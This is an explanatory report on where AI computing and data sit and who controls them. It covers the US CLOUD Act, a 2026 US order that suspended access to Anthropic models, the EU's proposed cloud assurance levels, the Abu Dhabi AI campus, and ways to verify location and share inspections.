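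| French-owned cloud with Nvidia chips | France | French and EU | The operator has the keys, Nvidia supplies chips and firmware |
| American-run data centre in Abu Dhabi | United Arab Emirates | Emirati and American | American companies, unless the customer holds the keys |
| Its own computer with an open-weight model | France | French and EU | The firm has the keys, manufacturers supply updates |

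### What American authorities can demand

The US Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which became law on 23 March 2018, requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", whichever country the data are in. Before the Act, Microsoft had argued in court that an American warrant did not cover e-mails on its servers in Ireland.

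Investigators using the Act generally need a judge's warrant for the contents of stored messages, though a subpoena can be enough for some account records. The provider can object that the demand conflicts with another country's law, but a court may still order it to comply. A University of Cologne legal opinion for Germany's interior ministry found that the Act also applies to data centres in the EU, according to *Cloud*, a German article on the EU's plans.

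On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned two Microsoft France managers. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* names them as Anton Carniaux, the legal director, and Pierre Lagarde, the technical director for the public sector. Carniaux, who testified under oath, said he could "not guarantee" that data on French citizens in Microsoft's French data centres would never go to the US government without France's consent, according to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house. He added that this had never happened. Microsoft also repeated that it would challenge American demands for European data, according to Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU*.

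His answer revealed no new legal power, and a manager at any other American cloud company would have had to give much the same answer. The answer was embarrassing mainly because these companies advertise storing data in Europe as a protection.

An AI provider that keeps no prompts has almost nothing to hand over, but a court can order it to keep future conversations. In May 2025 a US judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted until September. The order did not cover API customers whose contracts provided for zero data retention.

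### A service that stopped overnight

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

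According to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, Anthropic cut off Americans too because it could not identify users' nationality in real time. A user's e-mail address, payment details and internet address don't show their nationality. To apply such an order selectively, a provider would have to collect proof of nationality from everyone, a considerable loss of privacy even for the users it kept.

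Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. By its account, the letter gave no details of the concern, so the public had only the company's side of the technical dispute.

The order did not depend on where the chips were. If the Lyon firm had used Fable 5 on servers in Frankfurt, it would have lost the model at the same moment as a customer in Virginia, even though the servers still worked. An open-weight model would have kept running. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models, so the interruption was temporary, but a hospital that relied on one of them would have needed a replacement that night.

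European leaders have partly accepted this dependence. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in September 2026 that Europe need not develop frontier technology itself to get the most value from it, according to *Cloud*. A European-owned data centre that runs an American model can still lose access to the model, even if von der Leyen's approach makes economic sense.

### The EU's four levels

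The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, proposed on 3 June 2026, is the EU's main attempt to reduce such risks. The Commission reports that European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stagnated since. Three non-EU companies control more than 70% of the market.

The proposal would require cloud companies that serve public bodies to meet one of four "assurance levels". Public bodies would assess the risks of each activity to decide which level it needs. The table combines the criteria in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) and the account of level 4 in Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) with the shares of government data that *Cloud* says the Commission expects at each level:

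| Level | Main requirements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider is established in the EU and keeps its infrastructure and customers' data there | 70% |
| 2 | Staff are also in the EU, and safeguards prevent foreign access, interruption and sanctions | 20% |
| 3 | The provider is under EU control, or comes from a country the Commission has recognised, and its staff are EU citizens | 9% |
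| 4 | No foreign country or company controls the provider or its software, with no exception for recognised countries | 1% |

An American company's European subsidiary could meet level 1, which is mostly about residency, but a Chinese company's might not. Even level 1 requires a foreign-controlled provider to show that its home country does not make it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them, and China has had such a rule since 2021.

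At level 1, the provider assesses itself and a national authority reviews the evidence, but a small or medium-sized provider's declaration counts automatically. Providers at the higher levels must pay for an independent audit and have it reviewed every year. The weakest checks would therefore cover most of the data.

The Commission can recognise a foreign country for level 3 only if the country meets six conditions. For example, it must have no measures that could force a provider to interrupt service or apply foreign sanctions, or that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The June order to Anthropic closely matches what these conditions rule out. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the CLOUD Act makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach", according to Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*.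 American companies would probably have to work through European partners, as Google does with S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales.

Europe has already started to buy cloud services with foreign control in mind. The French government told the Assemblée nationale that the SecNumCloud qualification requires operators not to be subject to foreign extraterritorial laws. In April 2026 the Commission awarded four sovereign-cloud contracts, worth up to €180 million over six years, to groups led by Post Telecom, Proximus, StackIT and Scaleway, according to The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty*.

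### What the levels leave out

The annex excludes hardware from the criteria, so a French-owned cloud running on Nvidia chips could reach level 3. Level 4 is less clear, because the annex uses a legal definition of software that covers computer code in general. If that includes Nvidia's accelerator firmware and drivers, no cloud that depends on them could show that its software is free of foreign control, and Europe's most sensitive AI work would need other chips.

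Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could conflict with the requirements even at level 1, because all levels require customers' data, including telemetry, to stay in the EU unless the public body decides otherwise. The service, which Nvidia plans to make compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, normally sends its measurements to Nvidia. It is debatable whether a chip's power draw counts as the customer's data, but if a French ministry is the only tenant on a server, the measurements show when the ministry is busy. The offline mode might solve the problem if Nvidia accepts it for audits.

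European ownership also does not exempt a cloud company from American export rules. A French operator could still need a US licence to rent out H200s to Chinese companies on a large scale, because the rule on remote access applies to the chips regardless of who owns them. Level 2 requires safeguards against foreign sanctions that a provider's foreign owners might impose, but this operator has no foreign owner and is dependent because of its hardware.

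These rules are not yet law. The European Parliament's two lead negotiators presented a draft report in November 2026, but it is not Parliament's final position, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). Mondaq reports that adoption is targeted for late 2027, and the rules would apply only a year after they enter into force.

The European Parliament's draft report would replace much of the member states' discretion with a common list. Critical health information, social security and tax records would need level 3, while classified, defence and intelligence work would need level 4, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. The draft report would also require private companies in sectors such as energy and health to assess their critical activities. The Council, which represents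 the member states, has removed defence and national security from its own draft.

The required level depends on the organisation and its activity, and law firms are not among the sectors the draft would add. The same medical file could therefore require level 3 in a public hospital's system and no level once the hospital sends it to the patient's lawyer.

techUK, a British trade association, objects that Europe does not have enough cloud capacity of its own to replace foreign services, particularly with the six months that the draft report allows for migration. It has an interest in the outcome, because British companies could lose contracts at levels 3 and 4. But the Commission's own market figures support the point about capacity.

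### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates has taken almost the opposite approach and invited American companies to run AI data centres on its territory. In May 2025 the Emirati and US governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42, an Emirati technology group, is building it. The partners named OpenAI and Oracle as operators of the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, and planned to open its first 200 megawatts in 2026.

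The biggest group of H100s below the US threshold for remote access draws roughly a megawatt. Even the first part, at 200 megawatts, could therefore power about 200 such groups.

Chips for the UAE already needed a US licence before the November 2026 rule added five other countries, and this requirement gave Washington bargaining power. The US Commerce Department said that American companies would operate the data centres, and that only large American cloud companies and approved providers would have access to the computing, with customer checks. The UAE promised to align its national security rules with American ones and prevent diversion of the chips. In November 2025 the department allowed G42 itself to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements.

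The public announcements include little detail on how American officials would check compliance. If the operators are American, the Commerce Department can question them and examine their records in the United States, which is much easier than inspecting an Emirati company. The remote-access rule also covers the campus.

The UAE gets chips and nearby computing, but limited control. It could seize the buildings, cut their power or send in its police, but could not easily keep the services running if the American operators left. The US government could also stop deliveries, updates or access to the models.

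G42 also wants to host other countries' data and has promoted "digital embassies" to do so. Estonia set a small precedent with a 2017 agreement under which it keeps backup copies of important state registers in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg. Luxembourg's officials may not enter it without Estonia's permission. A foreign government's data in a digital embassy in Abu Dhabi would similarly be subject to that government's own law.

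Suppose Kenya used a data centre in the UAE to run an AI system that answers questions about citizens' tax records. An agreement with the UAE could stop Emirati police from demanding the records, but it would not bind the United States, whose courts could still demand them from an American operator. Kenya would also need a promise from the United States, or an operator and encryption keys outside American reach. Estonia's arrangement is simpler because it controls its own backup system, whereas Kenya would depend on someone else's chips and probably someone else's model.

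### What a region setting records

Customers who mainly want their data to stay in one country can often choose a region. When Anthropic introduced the `inference_geo` setting in early 2026, customers could choose "global", which let the model run anywhere, or "us", which kept it in the United States for a 10% higher price. The response includes a field showing where inference ran. A separate setting controls where Anthropic stores data.

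That field helps customers catch mistakes. A customer who asked for "us" can complain if the response shows something else. But Anthropic's own system fills in the field, so it records the company's routing decision and does not measure which chip did the work. If a software fault sent the request to Frankfurt while the field still showed "us", the customer would have no way to notice.

Timing the answer from outside does not help the Lyon firm much either, because it could not tell a longer route from a busy server. If a provider promised inference in France but used chips in Virginia, the detour of about 6,500 km each way would add at least 65 milliseconds through glass fibre. An H100 running a 70-billion-weight model takes at least 700 milliseconds to read a 10,000-token medical file, and the request may wait even longer in a queue.

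A stronger check would combine a delay test from a nearby landmark with an attestation that includes the public key the firm uses to encrypt the file. The firm would then know that the chip able to decrypt its file was within, say, 300 km of Lyon. No large provider appears to offer this, and it would still not show which country's courts can give the operator orders.

### Keys and local operators

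Customers can protect stored data from the CLOUD Act by holding the encryption keys themselves. According to BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle*, Microsoft says customers fully control encryption in its Sovereign Public Cloud. If Microsoft has no key, it can hand over only encrypted files.

This works well for an archive. For inference, the Lyon firm would have to release its key to an attested trusted execution environment. An American court could then order the cloud company to change its software, but that would change the measurements, and the firm could withhold the key. That is probably good enough for a law firm, but not for a defence ministry that fears the US government, because the chipmakers that could forge an attestation are also American.

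A customer who holds the encryption keys can stop the provider from reading new data, but the provider can still cut the service by switching off the machines.

A local operator does more to prevent an interruption. If a French company owns the servers and runs an open-weight model, an order to a company in California cannot stop them. The chips keep working even if the US government bans further sales, though the operator would have trouble replacing broken ones and might miss firmware updates that fix security flaws. Level 2 addresses part of this problem by requiring a documented migration plan in case a foreign software supplier fails or its government imposes restrictions.

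French and other European authorities can still demand data from that operator. Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have also let authorities in one member state send orders directly to providers in another. Using a local operator gives a client in Lyon a good deal of protection from American investigators but none from French ones.

### Inspection without seeing everything

States that share a data centre, or worry about each other's data centres, could control the checks jointly. Scher and Thiergart compare two ways of tracking chips. The chips can report their location remotely, or inspectors can visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Inspections could start immediately, without more secure chips, but they let inspectors see inside the building. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often make up for missing technology, so a state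 that refuses inspectors would have to wait for more secure chips.

Monitoring is easier if computing is concentrated, because fewer governments have to agree. A campus like Abu Dhabi's has that advantage. American and Emirati inspectors could count chips together, and each side could keep its own copy of the camera recordings.

Countries could also share control of attestation. Ansari points out that together they can set up certification authorities that none could build alone. As with the shared licensing keys proposed for chips, much depends on which countries help run them. An authority run by the United States and the United Arab Emirates might reassure both governments about smuggling, but it would give Kenya no say over its citizens' tax records.

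Governments can also make inspections less intrusive when they choose sites, by keeping AI servers apart from sensitive equipment. Suppose a 20-megawatt building contains 15 megawatts of AI servers and 5 megawatts of military communications equipment. An inspector who reads the building's electricity meter learns when the military is busy, and a network tap at the entrance copies military traffic. If the AI servers had their own building, power supply and cables, the inspector could check them without coming near the military equipment.

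India did something similar with nuclear power. Under a 2006 plan, it separated its civil facilities from its military ones and agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under international safeguards in return for access to foreign fuel and technology. The other eight stayed outside inspection, which critics saw as the main weakness of the deal.

Separate AI sites would have the same weakness if a state declared some and kept others for the military. They also cost more, since the two kinds of facility cannot share spare power or staff, and a building known to contain only AI servers is an easier target in a war. Inspectors would still have to check the work done there, because a separate building can serve a military customer over a cable. But separating the sites removes one legitimate reason for refusing inspectors entry, and it is much cheaper before construction than afterwards.

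### Oversight or domestic chips

Accepting oversight can be a reasonable bargain for a country that makes no advanced accelerators. The UAE could not have built a comparable campus quickly without American chips. It gives up some freedom to choose customers and discloses part of its operations, and in return it gets computing that would otherwise go elsewhere. The bargain is less attractive if the United States can add conditions once the buildings are finished, so such a state should want the original agreement to limit inspections and require notice of any suspension.

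China, by contrast, is moving away from American chips. After its regulator questioned Nvidia about back doors in 2025, officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. In November of that year, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres would have to use domestic AI chips. Using domestic chips protects these data centres from an American decision to stop updates or sales, but reduces their performance as long as Chinese chips are slower or scarcer. It also leaves American inspectors with hardware they have even less reason to trust.

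The EU is trying to keep access to American chips while it develops its own. The European Commission proposes that using processors designed or made in the EU would count towards a data centre's "strategic project" status, which can bring public support. In public tenders, bids could earn up to 15 of 120 points for European technology, including hardware, according to Inside Global Tech. That is enough to decide a close contest, but not to make up for a much slower accelerator.
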